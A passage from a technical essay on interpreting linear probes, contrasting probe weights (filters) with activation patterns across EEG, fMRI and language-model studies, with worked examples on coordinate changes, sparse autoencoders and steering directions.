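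EEG provides a more independent test, because physics limits what a true pattern can look like. A single small source in the brain produces a smooth map of voltages on the scalp, whose shape researchers can calculate. Haufe and colleagues analysed five minutes of data from 59 electrodes on a volunteer sitting with his eyes closed. They used a method that needs no labels to extract five components of the alpha rhythm, an oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second. For each component, they then looked for the single source that best explained its pattern and, for comparison, the single source that best explained its filter.

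When a source was fitted to each pattern, the map calculated from that source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the pattern. For the filters, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources fitted to the patterns were consistent with known alpha rhythms in the motor and visual systems. The sources fitted to the filters lay in the most superficial parts of the brain, and the fit would have placed them in the skull or skin if the software had allowed it. All five filters also had their largest weights over the middle of the head, even though some of the components came from the back of it. The close fit to the patterns shows that they have a physically plausible form, but the true sources are unknown, so some of the fitted locations may be wrong.

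Filters are sometimes less misleading. Haufe and colleagues also analysed simultaneous fMRI and electrode recordings from the visual cortex of a macaque. The filter for the electrical activity had its highest weights about five seconds before the fMRI response, which is the expected delay. The pattern showed the same peak more clearly, and a dip at about 15 seconds.

### The pattern of a Fisher probe

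For one important class of probes, the pattern turns out to be the difference of means. The Fisher direction is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance. If the pattern formula used the same matrix, the result would be immediate, since ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. But the formula uses the total covariance, and for two classes of equal size

Σₓ = Σ + ¼δδᵀ

and therefore

Σₓw = δ + ¼δ(δᵀw) = (1 + ¼δᵀw)δ

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the pattern still points along δ. Unequal class sizes change only the factor of ¼.

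A least-squares probe, which minimises the squared difference between score and label, also gives a pattern proportional to δ, the difference between the class means. Its weights are Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the label, so multiplying by Σₓ gives Cov(x, y), the covariance of each channel with the label. For labels of +1 and −1 and classes of equal size, this is δ/2. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive these results for neural network activations in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They note that the least-squares and Fisher probes have the same direction because their covariance matrices differ only by a term along δ.

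A pure suppressor has the same average in both classes, so its entry in the pattern is exactly zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) states this result for linear discriminant analysis without a penalty. The pattern therefore shows how each variable relates to the class on its own, not how it relates to the class given the other variables.

Fel and colleagues also explain what the pattern gives up in exchange. For any direction of length 1, and for classes of equal size,

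(distance between the class means)² = 4 × R² × variance

Here R² is the squared correlation between the label and the data projected onto a direction. The Fisher direction maximises R², while the difference of means maximises R² times the variance of the projected data. In the Gaussian example, the filter detects the label better than the pattern does (R² of 0.84 versus 0.69), but the data vary much less along the filter (variance of 0.53 versus 3.27).

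This matters to anyone who, like the surgeon, wants to remove a signal. If a researcher deletes the filter's direction from the Gaussian example by subtracting each point's component along (1, 2), the class means are still 2.7 apart along the remaining direction, and a new probe classifies about 90% of the examples correctly. Deleting the pattern's direction instead leaves only channel 2, where every probe performs at chance. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, subtracting a multiple of one fixed direction can remove all linearly readable information about a signal only if that direction is the signal's pattern.

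They also tested the two directions on an image classifier. In its training images, the type of bird always matched the background, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the background alone. They added a penalty that discouraged it from responding to changes along a chosen direction. On the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst, accuracy was about 61% to 63% with the Fisher direction and above 94% with the difference of means. Some directions a little beyond the difference of means worked about equally well, so the experiment favours directions near the pattern over the filter but doesn't show that the pattern itself is best.

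*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the pattern and the filter with the true change in a network's activations when a feature is added to an image. The researchers added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds with different parts. They had each image with and without the feature, so they could measure the change directly. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true change than the filter was, but the filter separated the two classes better.

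The pattern succeeds partly because of how this test is designed. If an added feature is unrelated to the rest of the image, the average change across pairs of images equals the difference of means, apart from sampling error. The informative result is how far the filter deviated from the true change in networks that process real images.

### What the transformation adds

Someone with labelled data can compute the difference of means without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues accept that, for Fisher and least-squares probes, the transformation adds nothing to a separate comparison of each channel with the label. In their simulation, each channel's covariance with the label was as accurate as any of the patterns.

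Researchers who want a steering direction can also compute it directly from class averages. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained regularized probes on activations from two language models. The probes predicted whether an activation from the model's written reasoning would make the model answer correctly when copied into a run without reasoning. They built their steering directions from class averages rather than the probes' weights, because the weights also cancel noise and need not point along the difference between the classes.

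Some directions, such as the alpha components, come without labels, so there are no classes to average. In the simulation, Haufe and colleagues also extracted the signal without labels, by searching for a component with a non-Gaussian distribution, and its pattern also resembled the true one. In language models, sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. Fel and colleagues point out that an autoencoder already contains both filters and patterns. Its encoder works as a filter because it computes how active a feature is, and its decoder works as a pattern because it writes the feature back into the activation. They recommend using the encoder to detect a feature and the decoder to specify its direction.

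The transformation also shows how each channel varies with a particular probe's score, whereas the difference of means shows how it varies with the labels. The two results differ when the probe is imperfect or has a strong penalty. Because the transformation uses scores, a researcher can also run a finished probe on unlabelled text and compute the transformation from its scores on that text.

The formula also gives the filter from the pattern, since the filter is proportional to Σₓ⁻¹a. If two datasets contain the same signal but different noise, a researcher can therefore use the pattern from the first to compute a suitable filter for the second.

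Some evidence suggests that patterns can be more reliable than comparisons with the label. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) reports how well results from two halves of a sample agree when models predict people's traits from brain connections. With 2,600 participants, average agreement for patterns was 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, where 1 is perfect. The patterns were much more reliable than the original weights, and also more reliable than each connection's correlation with the trait. But results from two halves can agree and still be wrong, and the study compared patterns with correlation, which also did worse than covariance in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues.

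Appendix D of *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticises the transformation because the pattern depends on the weights only through the scores they produce. The researchers trained two linear models to predict people's age from brain scans and prevented each from using a different set of large brain areas. Both models had an average error within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their patterns looked very similar, and neither showed which areas its model could not use.

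The criticism is right that the pattern can't show which inputs a probe uses. If two channels are identical and the probe uses only one, both have the same entry in the pattern. This would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the probe uses, so the engineer should look at the weights instead. But the pattern is suitable for finding where the brain expresses age, because the areas a model ignores still change with age.

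*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests avoiding the problem by interpreting a model's accuracy instead of its weights. To locate a signal, researchers can train a separate small decoder on the neighbourhood of each voxel and map the accuracies, a method called searchlight analysis. High accuracy shows that information is present somewhere in the neighbourhood, but not which voxels carry it. The paper warns that the weights of encoding models can be hard to interpret too. This is a concern when a model predicts each channel from many stimulus features, but less so for a single probe, whose forward model has only one signal.

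### Poor scores and correlated signals

A pattern is only as good as the score it comes from. If the filter leaves noise in the score, the channels that contain this noise will covary with it and get nonzero entries in the pattern. The Gaussian example shows the size of the effect for four filters, with each pattern scaled so that its larger entry is 1 or −1:

| Filter | Examples misclassified | Pattern |
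|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the best filter | 1% | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.26), a strong penalty | 5% | (1, −0.08) |
| (1, 0), channel 1 alone | 7% | (1, −0.09) |
| (0, 1), channel 2 alone | 50% | (−1, 0.5) |

The error is small in the second and third rows. The last filter extracts only noise, and its pattern correctly describes how that noise appears in the two channels, but a reader can't tell from the pattern alone that it describes noise rather than the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a decoder's accuracy on held-out data before interpreting its pattern, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* also advises caution when accuracy is low.

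The pattern also depends on the units of the channels. Suppose the label has a standard deviation of 1. An electrode near the brain process under study has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so its covariance with the label is 0.8. Another electrode picks up eye movements with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.05, so its covariance is 2.5, and the eye movements would dominate the pattern. Haufe and colleagues say that this result is technically not wrong, but that a map of correlations may be more useful in such a case. Correlation measures how consistently a channel changes with the label, rather than how much it changes, which is what covariance measures.

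Even when the score is accurate, the pattern includes every channel that varies with the signal, for whatever reason. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also show the channels of the other. Haufe and colleagues distinguish this from misinterpreting a suppressor's weight, because these channels really are statistically related to the signal. But the relation may come from how the brain works or from a badly designed experiment, and they say data analysis can't tell which.

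*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* compared brain scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease (average age 77) with those of 336 healthy people (average age 44). When the forward model included age, the map of the disease highlighted shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. When the model left age out, the map mainly showed the effects of ageing. Diagnostic accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.4%, which would not have revealed that the second map was misleading.

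## What counts as a channel and as noise inside a language model

An activation pattern has one entry per channel, so it shows where a signal is expressed only if the channels themselves are meaningful. Electrodes have positions on the scalp and voxels have positions in the head, but an entry of a language model's residual stream has no position. Haufe and colleagues let any quantity computed from the measurements be a channel, so their mathematics applies to activations unchanged, but what the result means depends on which channels the researcher chooses.

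### Candidates for "where"

The obvious candidate for a channel is a coordinate, one entry of the residual stream. Every sublayer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. In many models, an engineer could rotate the whole stream and adjust these matrices to match, which would change the numbers in every coordinate but leave the outputs the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a related result for the last layer. Suppose two models with activations of the same dimension give every token the same score on every input. If the activations span the whole space and the unembeddings have full rank, one model's final activations are the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine its coordinates. They are not completely arbitrary, though, because training can make some of them unusual. For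 example, a few often take far larger values than the rest.

Neurons are less arbitrary units than the coordinates of the residual stream. A feed-forward sublayer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixed the neurons would change the result. It therefore makes sense to ask which neuron responds to something, although one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention sublayer, are also distinct parts of the model. Each head selects earlier tokens to read from and adds its own vector to the stream. A researcher can record or replace one head's output, but that output is also a vector with its own coordinates.

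Layers and token positions are the closest thing a language model has to places, because the architecture fixes both. But the position that holds a piece of information can change from layer to layer. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave models a sentence, such as one saying that a linguist will see a student, followed by a passive version to complete with "linguist". They replaced a single activation with the matching one from a prompt about a different person and measured how much the answer changed. The replacement changed the answer at the subject's position in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

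The remaining candidates are directions and the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are learned rather than built in. A direction in activation space does not depend on any list of channels, which makes it an attractive way to say where a signal is. But "direction" could mean the direction in which activations move when the signal changes, or the direction of the weights that read the signal. These are different kinds of object, and they behave differently when the coordinates change.

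### A change of coordinates

Let an invertible matrix B turn every activation h into h′ = Bh. With a single signal, the forward model is h = as + ε, so

h′ = (Ba)s + Bε

and the new pattern is a′ = Ba. The filter has to give every text the same score as before:

w′ᵀh′ = w′ᵀBh = wᵀh

This holds for every h only if Bᵀw′ = w, so the new filter is w′ = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w, where (Bᵀ)⁻¹ is the inverse transpose of B. The product of filter and pattern stays the same, because w′ᵀa′ = wᵀB⁻¹Ba = wᵀa.

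Take the Gaussian example, with filter (1, 2) and pattern (1, 0). Keep channel 1 as it is and replace channel 2 with the sum of the two channels:

B = [1, 0; 1, 1]

a′ = (1, 1)

w′ = (−1, 2)

The new filter gives −channel 1 + 2 × (channel 1 + channel 2), which equals the old score. Channel 1 contains the same numbers as before, and its entry in the pattern is still 1. Its weight in the filter has gone from 1 to −1 only because the other channel changed.

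This matters when a researcher adds a vector to an activation. Adding the pattern has the same effect in both coordinate systems, but the effect of adding the filter depends on the coordinates. Adding the new filter, (−1, 2), in the new coordinates is equivalent to adding (−1, 3) in the old ones, where the filter was (1, 2).

Rotations are an exception. The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so filters and patterns change in the same way and the angles between them stay the same. The distinction matters more when activations are stretched, which researchers often do by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas divide each weight of such a probe by the coordinate's standard deviation to get the filter for the original activations. To get the pattern, each entry must be multiplied by the standard deviation instead.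 Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. If the probe gives them equal weights after standardisation, their weights on the original activations are in the ratio 1 to 100, whereas equal pattern entries would end up in the ratio 100 to 1.

Moving a probe between models raises the same problem. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) notes that a probe trained on one model can fail on another even if their activations have the same geometry, because the solution's direction may have shifted. One remedy is to learn a linear map between the two models' activations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* tests this with probes that predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is important. The maps reproduced the target model's activations with an average cosine of at least 0.98, yet the probes were much less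 accurate on the mapped activations. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 79% to 69% when the activations were mapped from a related 1.5-billion-parameter model. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 78% to between 50% and 55%, depending on the source model.

The researchers leave open whether the models represent importance differently or the maps lose the part that the probes read. The second explanation is plausible because they fitted the maps by minimising squared error, which depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A filter may rely on directions with little variation, where a map can make large relative errors that barely change the average cosine.

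### Noise from the model's other features

Noise in brain recordings comes from measurement error, artefacts and other brain processes. In a language model, almost all the noise comes from other processes in the model, because researchers can record activations exactly and the same text produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding. When two true statements have different activations, they differ in topic, length, grammar, style or something else that the model responds to.

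Fel and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of concepts, each multiplied by its own direction, plus a remainder. The directions need not be perpendicular, and when two overlap, reading one concept accurately requires cancelling the other. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, since a space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Researchers use the term superposition for this packing of features into shared dimensions.

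Consider a toy model with two channels and three independent features. Truth is +1 or −1 and lies along (1, 0). Formality lies along (0.6, 0.8) and a sports topic along (−0.6, 0.8), and both have bell-shaped distributions. The best filter for truth depends on how much the other two features vary in the texts used to train the probe:

| Variance of formality | Variance of sports topic | Best weights | Examples misclassified |
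|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, −0.75) | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | (1, −0.45) | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0.75) | 0% |

The model and its pattern for truth, (1, 0), are the same in every row, and only the texts differ. Channel 2 never expresses truth, but its weight can be negative, zero or positive depending on the texts. When only one other feature varies, the filter can be perpendicular to it and remove it completely. When both vary, no direction in two dimensions is perpendicular to both and still detects truth, so removing more of one can mean removing less of the other.

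Researchers who probe a language model partly choose the noise, because they choose the texts. They can use texts that are all equally formal, for example, whereas an experimenter who records brain activity can't switch off a volunteer's heartbeat. Two researchers who choose different texts may therefore get different weights from the same model, even if it represents truth in only one way.

### Layer-by-layer probing and searchlights

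One way to avoid interpreting weights is to train a separate probe at each layer and compare their accuracies. This resembles searchlight analysis, with a layer in place of the neighbourhood of a voxel. According to Haufe and colleagues, such accuracies are interpretable in a way that weights are not. They also don't depend on the coordinates. For any invertible B, the filter (Bᵀ)⁻¹w gives the same scores as before, so the best linear probe is equally accurate in either system. (A penalty on large weights can break this equivalence.)

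A layer is a large region with thousands of channels. Unlike neighbouring patches of brain tissue, each layer adds to the residual stream it receives from the layer before. If layer 5 writes a signal and no later layer removes it, probes will find it at every layer from 5 onwards. High accuracy at layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 computed anything about the signal. The layer where accuracy first rises is more informative, because it shows by which layer the information is available to a linear probe.

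*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* combines this method with probes that take all layers as input, and applies both to five reasoning models. It labels a step important if removing it along with the dispensable steps would stop the model from reliably reaching the right answer. Probes on single layers had similar accuracies, so they did not single out any layer. All of them were less accurate than a probe that used every layer and averaged over the step's tokens. The study concludes that the features behind importance are distributed across the model.

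The similar accuracies support this conclusion in that each layer alone contains some information about importance. The combined probe's advantage is weaker evidence, because other layers can also help by cancelling noise. Suppose layer 20 contains the signal plus the topic of the problem, and layer 5 contains only the topic. A probe that uses both layers can subtract out the topic and beat any single-layer probe, even though only layer 20 contains the signal. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compute the covariance between the combined probe's score and each layer's channels. A layer that only cancels noise would have covariances near zero, provided the score is accurate.

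Accuracy maps also need a baseline. For comparison, the study trained probes on activations from randomly initialised models. These probes did worse than those on trained models but still beat chance, presumably because an untrained network passes on some information about the words in its input. Above-chance accuracy at a layer therefore does not by itself show that training produced a representation there.

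### Probe weights projected onto the vocabulary

The same researchers also tried to find out what their probes detect by interpreting the weights. They took a linear probe trained on the activations of all layers together, split its weight vector into one part per layer, and applied the logit lens to each part. The resulting token lists made no sense at any layer they tried, for any model or dataset. In one list, more than half of the top tokens were three-digit numbers, and another included "Haarlem" and "Cartoon". They concluded that the probes don't seem to rely on vocabulary directions that people can easily interpret.

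This procedure treats a filter as if it were a pattern. A pattern is a change in the activation, so the unembedding gives the corresponding change in each token's score. A filter is like a row of the unembedding, which is used to compute one token's score from the final activation, rather than a change in the activation.

A change of coordinates B shows the difference. To keep the model's outputs the same, the unembedding U has to become UB⁻¹, as in the theorem of Lee and Kondor. The projection of a pattern a is then UB⁻¹Ba = Ua, the same as before, but the projection of a filter w becomes UB⁻¹(Bᵀ)⁻¹w, which generally differs from Uw. In the Gaussian example, a token whose row in the unembedding is (1, 0) gets a value of 1 from the pattern in both coordinate systems. The filter gives it 1 in the old system and −1 in the new one, so the token could move from the top of the list to the bottom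 even though the model's outputs and the probe's scores stay the same.

That does not prove that a meaningful list existed. The logit lens may not suit the middle layers, and single tokens may not be a natural way to express importance. Joint training also means that some of one layer's weights may only cancel noise that appears in other layers.

A better test would project patterns instead. For each layer, the researchers could compute the covariance between the probe's score and the activations, averaged over the tokens of each step. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed patterns for their own probes in essentially this way. An even simpler option is to subtract the average activation of removable steps from that of important ones, which avoids the probe's errors. The linear probe that used all layers was right only 75% to 80% of the time on the larger set of problems. For middle layers, the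 researchers could also try the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. They would use only the linear part of the correction, because a pattern is a difference between activations.

The test would need two controls. Patterns for shuffled labels would show how meaningful a list of tokens can look by chance, and patterns for a property with an obvious vocabulary, such as whether a step contains a number, would show whether the method works at that layer. If the patterns for importance gave sensible tokens, the earlier failure probably came from projecting a filter. If they gave nonsense while the number control succeeded, the original conclusion would be much stronger. Even sensible tokens would need checking, because a pattern includes anything that tends to occur with importance. For example, a list of digits and equals signs might only mean that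 important steps contain more arithmetic.

### Autoencoder features as channels

Many researchers hope that the features of a sparse autoencoder will be better channels than coordinates, because people can often describe what makes a feature active. Each feature has an encoder vector, which works as a filter, and a decoder vector, which works as a pattern. Fel and colleagues note that these two vectors are the same only if the features' directions are all perpendicular.

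Fel and colleagues give feature absorption as evidence that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ in practice. In absorption, a narrow feature represents what a broader feature normally would, and the broader feature stays inactive. For example, a feature for one particular word may also write the direction for "begins with S", so the general "begins with S" feature stays inactive on that word. According to them, a feature's encoder vector bends away from features that occur together with it, while its decoder vector does not. The encoder vector therefore partly reflects those other features, which makes it a misleading choice for the feature's own direction.

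The decoder vector also differs from the pattern given by the covariance with a single score, because it describes what the feature adds to the activation when all other features stay fixed. If features 1 and 2 tend to be active together, the covariance of the activations with feature 1 also contains some of feature 2's decoder vector. The decoder vector is therefore better for describing one feature's own contribution, while the covariance is better for describing everything that changes along with that feature.

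A probe can also take the features' activity as input instead of the raw activation. Researchers usually add a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which leaves a short list of features with descriptions. This list is easier to read than thousands of unlabeled coordinates, but the weights still form a filter. A feature for fiction might get a negative weight in a truth probe because true statements in the training data contain less fiction. It might also get a negative weight because another feature in the probe responds to both truth and fiction, and subtracting the fiction feature cancels the fiction part of that response. In the second case, deleting the fiction feature as irrelevant would make the probe worse.

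Haufe and colleagues warn that a sparse filter doesn't imply a sparse pattern. A filter with few nonzero weights may extract a signal that many channels express. In the earlier two-channel example with a noise correlation of 0.5, the filter (2, 0) had a pattern proportional to (2, 1). A filter with many nonzero weights may also extract a signal that only one channel expresses, as in the heartbeat example, where the filter (1, −1) had the pattern (1, 0). If ten autoencoder features respond to a concept, the penalty may leave nonzero weights on only two of them, and that short list would greatly understate how many features express the concept.

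The remedy is to compute the covariance of every feature with the probe's score, including features with zero weight. Researchers who want a short list can put the penalty on the pattern instead of the filter. Haufe and colleagues do this by choosing the pattern a that minimises

sum of (h − as)² + λ × (sum of the absolute entries of a)

where the first sum runs over all examples and channels. With a single score, this fits each channel separately. It moves every entry towards zero and sets the smallest entries to exactly zero. In their simulation, the penalised patterns were about as accurate as the unpenalised ones, and they point out that the penalty helps only if the signal really is confined to a few channels.

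Sparsity also depends on the choice of channels. Lee and Kondor converted full quadratic probes, which also use products of pairs of coordinates, to new coordinates and reproduced the original scores almost exactly. Quadratic probes restricted to a few such products failed under the same change. So a short list of autoencoder features is partly a result of how the autoencoder divided up the activation.

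The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to steering vectors built from sparse probes. One recipe sums the selected features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's probe weight. The decoder vectors are patterns, but the probe weights form a filter and may partly serve to cancel noise. If D is the matrix of decoder vectors, the recipe gives D times the filter over features, whereas the activation pattern is D times the pattern over features, apart from any part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

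Even for detection alone, the benefit of autoencoder features is uncertain. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which these features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines. The main reason to use them is therefore that they are readable, so it is important to read the right vector.

### Probes as sums of examples and as unbinding vectors

Leask and Al Moubayed describe probes with examples instead of channels. They rewrite a linear probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, with no loss of task performance. A researcher can then read the texts that produced those activations, which is more informative than a list of coordinates.

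The texts alone can't show whether the direction is a filter or a pattern. In the heartbeat example, take the case where signal and heartbeat are both +1, with activation (2, 1), and the case where the signal is −1 and the heartbeat is +1, with activation (0, 1). Then

pattern (1, 0) = 0.5 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 1)

filter (1, −1) = 0.5 × (2, 1) − 1.5 × (0, 1)

The coefficients in the two sums matter as much as the examples. Both sums use the same two examples with the same signs, but the pattern gives them weights of equal size, so the heartbeat cancels. The filter gives the second example extra negative weight, which produces the −1 on the heartbeat channel.

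Leask and Al Moubayed also report that their probes are invariant to affine transformations (an invertible matrix followed by a shift). A list of texts and coefficients doesn't refer to coordinates, so it carries over easily to another version of the model. But if a matrix B multiplies every activation, it also multiplies their weighted sum, so the sum changes as a pattern does. The dot product of this sum with a new activation then stays the same for every text only if B is a rotation. For other matrices, invariant scores need a product that changes with the coordinates, such as one weighted by the inverse covariance of the data. The practical motive for invariance is that probes trained on a base model often do poorly after fine-tuning. Leask and Al Moubayed found that in some cases this was partly due to simple transformations of parts of the activation space, so the model had changed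 less than the probe's failure suggested.

Zhang and McCoy instead start from a theory of what an activation contains, called a tensor product representation. In this theory, the model binds each piece of content, called a filler, to a role. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" fills the subject role and "chef" the object role. Each filler and each role has its own vector, and binding multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The representation of the sentence is the sum of the results for all its filler–role pairs.

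In the theory, an unbinding vector recovers the filler of one role. Its dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. The role vectors are therefore patterns, and the unbinding vectors are filters. The heartbeat example has this structure if the fillers are single numbers. The signal's role vector is (1, 0) and the heartbeat's is (1, 1), because the heartbeat appears in both channels. The unbinding vectors are (1, −1) for the signal and (0, 1) for the heartbeat. The first contains a −1 because it has to be perpendicular to the heartbeat's role vector. Haufe and colleagues treat this case separately. It has as many signals as channels and no leftover noise, and the matrix of patterns is the inverse transpose of the matrix of filters.

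To test whether real models fit this description, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of one fixed form, with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and 5 verbs. They trained an encoder to predict a model's activation at the full stop from the sentence's fillers and roles. Inverting the encoder and unbinding each role gave them linear probes for the subject, verb and object without training a classifier. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones. Zhang and McCoy also built autoencoders this way, taking the encoder vectors from unbinding and using the pseudoinverse of the autoencoder's encoder as the decoder. For three language models, a typical feature of these autoencoders had a 95% to 99.9% chance of being more active on a sentence containing its concept than on one without it.

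These results support the view that a probe mainly has to separate overlapping features, but the test was easy. The encoder explained more than 60% of the variance in the language models' activations, compared with more than 90% for models designed to produce sentence embeddings. A probe built from the pseudoinverse ignores how the unexplained part varies, whereas a trained probe can learn to cancel it. Their similar accuracies suggest that there was little to gain from doing so here. Ordinary text varies in many more ways than these sentences, so the trained probe could have a larger advantage there, and its weights would then depend more on noise that the theory leaves out.

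## How far probe weights and activation patterns differ in practice

Anyone who has trained a probe can compute its activation pattern and the cosine between that pattern and the probe's weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for 150 probes on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that the weights and the pattern pointed in very different directions.

### 150 probes on two language models

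The probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning can lead the model to the right answer. To label the activations, Mehrafarin and Konstas asked each model every question twice, once telling it to reason step by step and once telling it to give only the answer. They copied one activation at a time from the reasoning into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" if it was not.

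The 9,120 questions came from 25 tasks, including arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and film recommendations. They yielded about 1.8 million labelled activations per layer for Llama and 2.2 million for Qwen. On average across tasks, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were labelled as recovering.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a separate probe for each task at each of three late layers in each model. They standardised every coordinate, discarded failed activations at random until the classes were equal in size, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. They tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and kept the one with the best AUROC on held-out questions. Activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so they put all activations from one question in the same fifth of the data.

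At the middle of the three layers, the probes' average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Activations early in the reasoning are labeled "recovering" more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting position. But control probes that could learn only the success rate at each position reached about 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, which rules out position as the main explanation.

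To compare the vectors, Mehrafarin and Konstas first converted the weights back to the scale of the original activations. They also checked stability. Each probe had five versions, each trained on a different four fifths of the questions, and they took the cosine of the least similar pair. The medians over all the probes were:

| Vectors compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
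| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of versions | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns, least similar pair of versions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 between a weight vector and its pattern is an angle of about 73 degrees, and a cosine of 0.23 is about 77 degrees. At a cosine of 0.30, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the pattern has 91% of the vector's squared length. The cosine can't be negative, because the dot product of a weight vector with its own pattern is proportional to the variance of the score.

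The agreement between the pattern and the difference of means is less surprising. On the training data, the best fit of a logistic regression without a penalty gives each channel the same covariance with the predicted probability as with the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the patterns on the training data, so the patterns were bound to be close to the difference of means. The result does show that the penalty, and the use of scores instead of probabilities, made little difference.

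Sampling error explains only a small part of the gap between weights and patterns. If five unit vectors all have a cosine of c with each other, each has a cosine of √((1 + 4c)/5) with their average, which is 0.93 for c = 0.82. Averaging the five versions of a typical Llama probe would therefore raise its cosine with the pattern only from 0.30 to about 0.32. But any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so weights trained on entirely separate questions would probably agree less.

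### Noise cancelling and unequal scales

The cosine between a probe's filter and its pattern can be low even when the channels share no noise, so a low cosine does not show that most of the weight vector serves to cancel shared noise. In the earlier example, two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Suppose they are uncorrelated and the probe gives them equal weights after standardisation. On the original activations, the filter is then (1, 100) and the pattern is (100, 1), so their cosine is 0.02, although neither coordinate is a suppressor.

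Language model activations often have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, so unequal scales probably explain some of the gap. Computing the same cosine on standardised activations, where every coordinate has a variance of 1, would show how much. If the cosine stayed low, that would suggest correlated noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas report only the cosine for the original activations, which suits their purpose of finding a steering vector but does not show how many coordinates are suppressors.

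### A more reassuring result from brain recordings

Some neuroscientists think the warning about weights is too broad. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that the examples from Haufe and colleagues had weak signals and a lot of noise. They tested a wider range of cases with electrocorticography, which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain.

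They started with five minutes of recordings from an epilepsy patient who was resting with closed eyes, and used the 38 electrodes with clean signals. They divided the recording into trials and assigned each at random to condition A or B. They then added an artificial signal to the A trials, so they knew exactly which channels contained it, while the noise and its correlations came from a real brain. The number of channels with the signal ranged from 2 to all 38, or about 5% to 100%. The strength of the signal ranged from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trial. (This unit is smaller than the noise in a single trial, because averaging removes much of the noise.)

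For each combination, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two classifiers: a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap, and a sparse method that treats each channel as a group and can drop whole channels. They ranked the channels by the size of their weights and counted false positives, meaning highly ranked channels without the signal. False positives appeared only when the signal was weak. They rarely reached the top ten, especially if the signal was strong and spread over many channels. The researchers conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where two conditions differ, but that it is hard to know whether this is true of a particular dataset.

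The top-ten result is weak evidence about signals confined to a few channels. If only 2 of the 38 channels contain the signal, the top ten must include 8 that don't. According to Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda, typically only 2% to 20% of channels in real recordings of this kind respond to a given condition, which is fewer than eight out of 38.

They also report that the support vector machine's channel weights had an average cosine of 0.84 with the true signal, while the sparse method's weights averaged 0.72. These figures ignore the signs of the weights, so they need a baseline. If the signal were equally strong wherever it appeared, a map with the same weight on every channel would have an average cosine of about 0.69 over the same range of cases. The support vector machine clearly beats this baseline, and the sparse method barely does.

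The benefit of a strong signal also depends on the classifier. A support vector machine that separates the classes completely has weights along the shortest line between the two clouds of points. If the clouds are far apart compared with their width, that line is nearly parallel to the difference of means. The Fisher direction, w = Σ⁻¹δ, stays the same when δ doubles, because every weight doubles too. In the Gaussian example, the suppressor therefore has twice the weight of channel 1 however strong the signal is.

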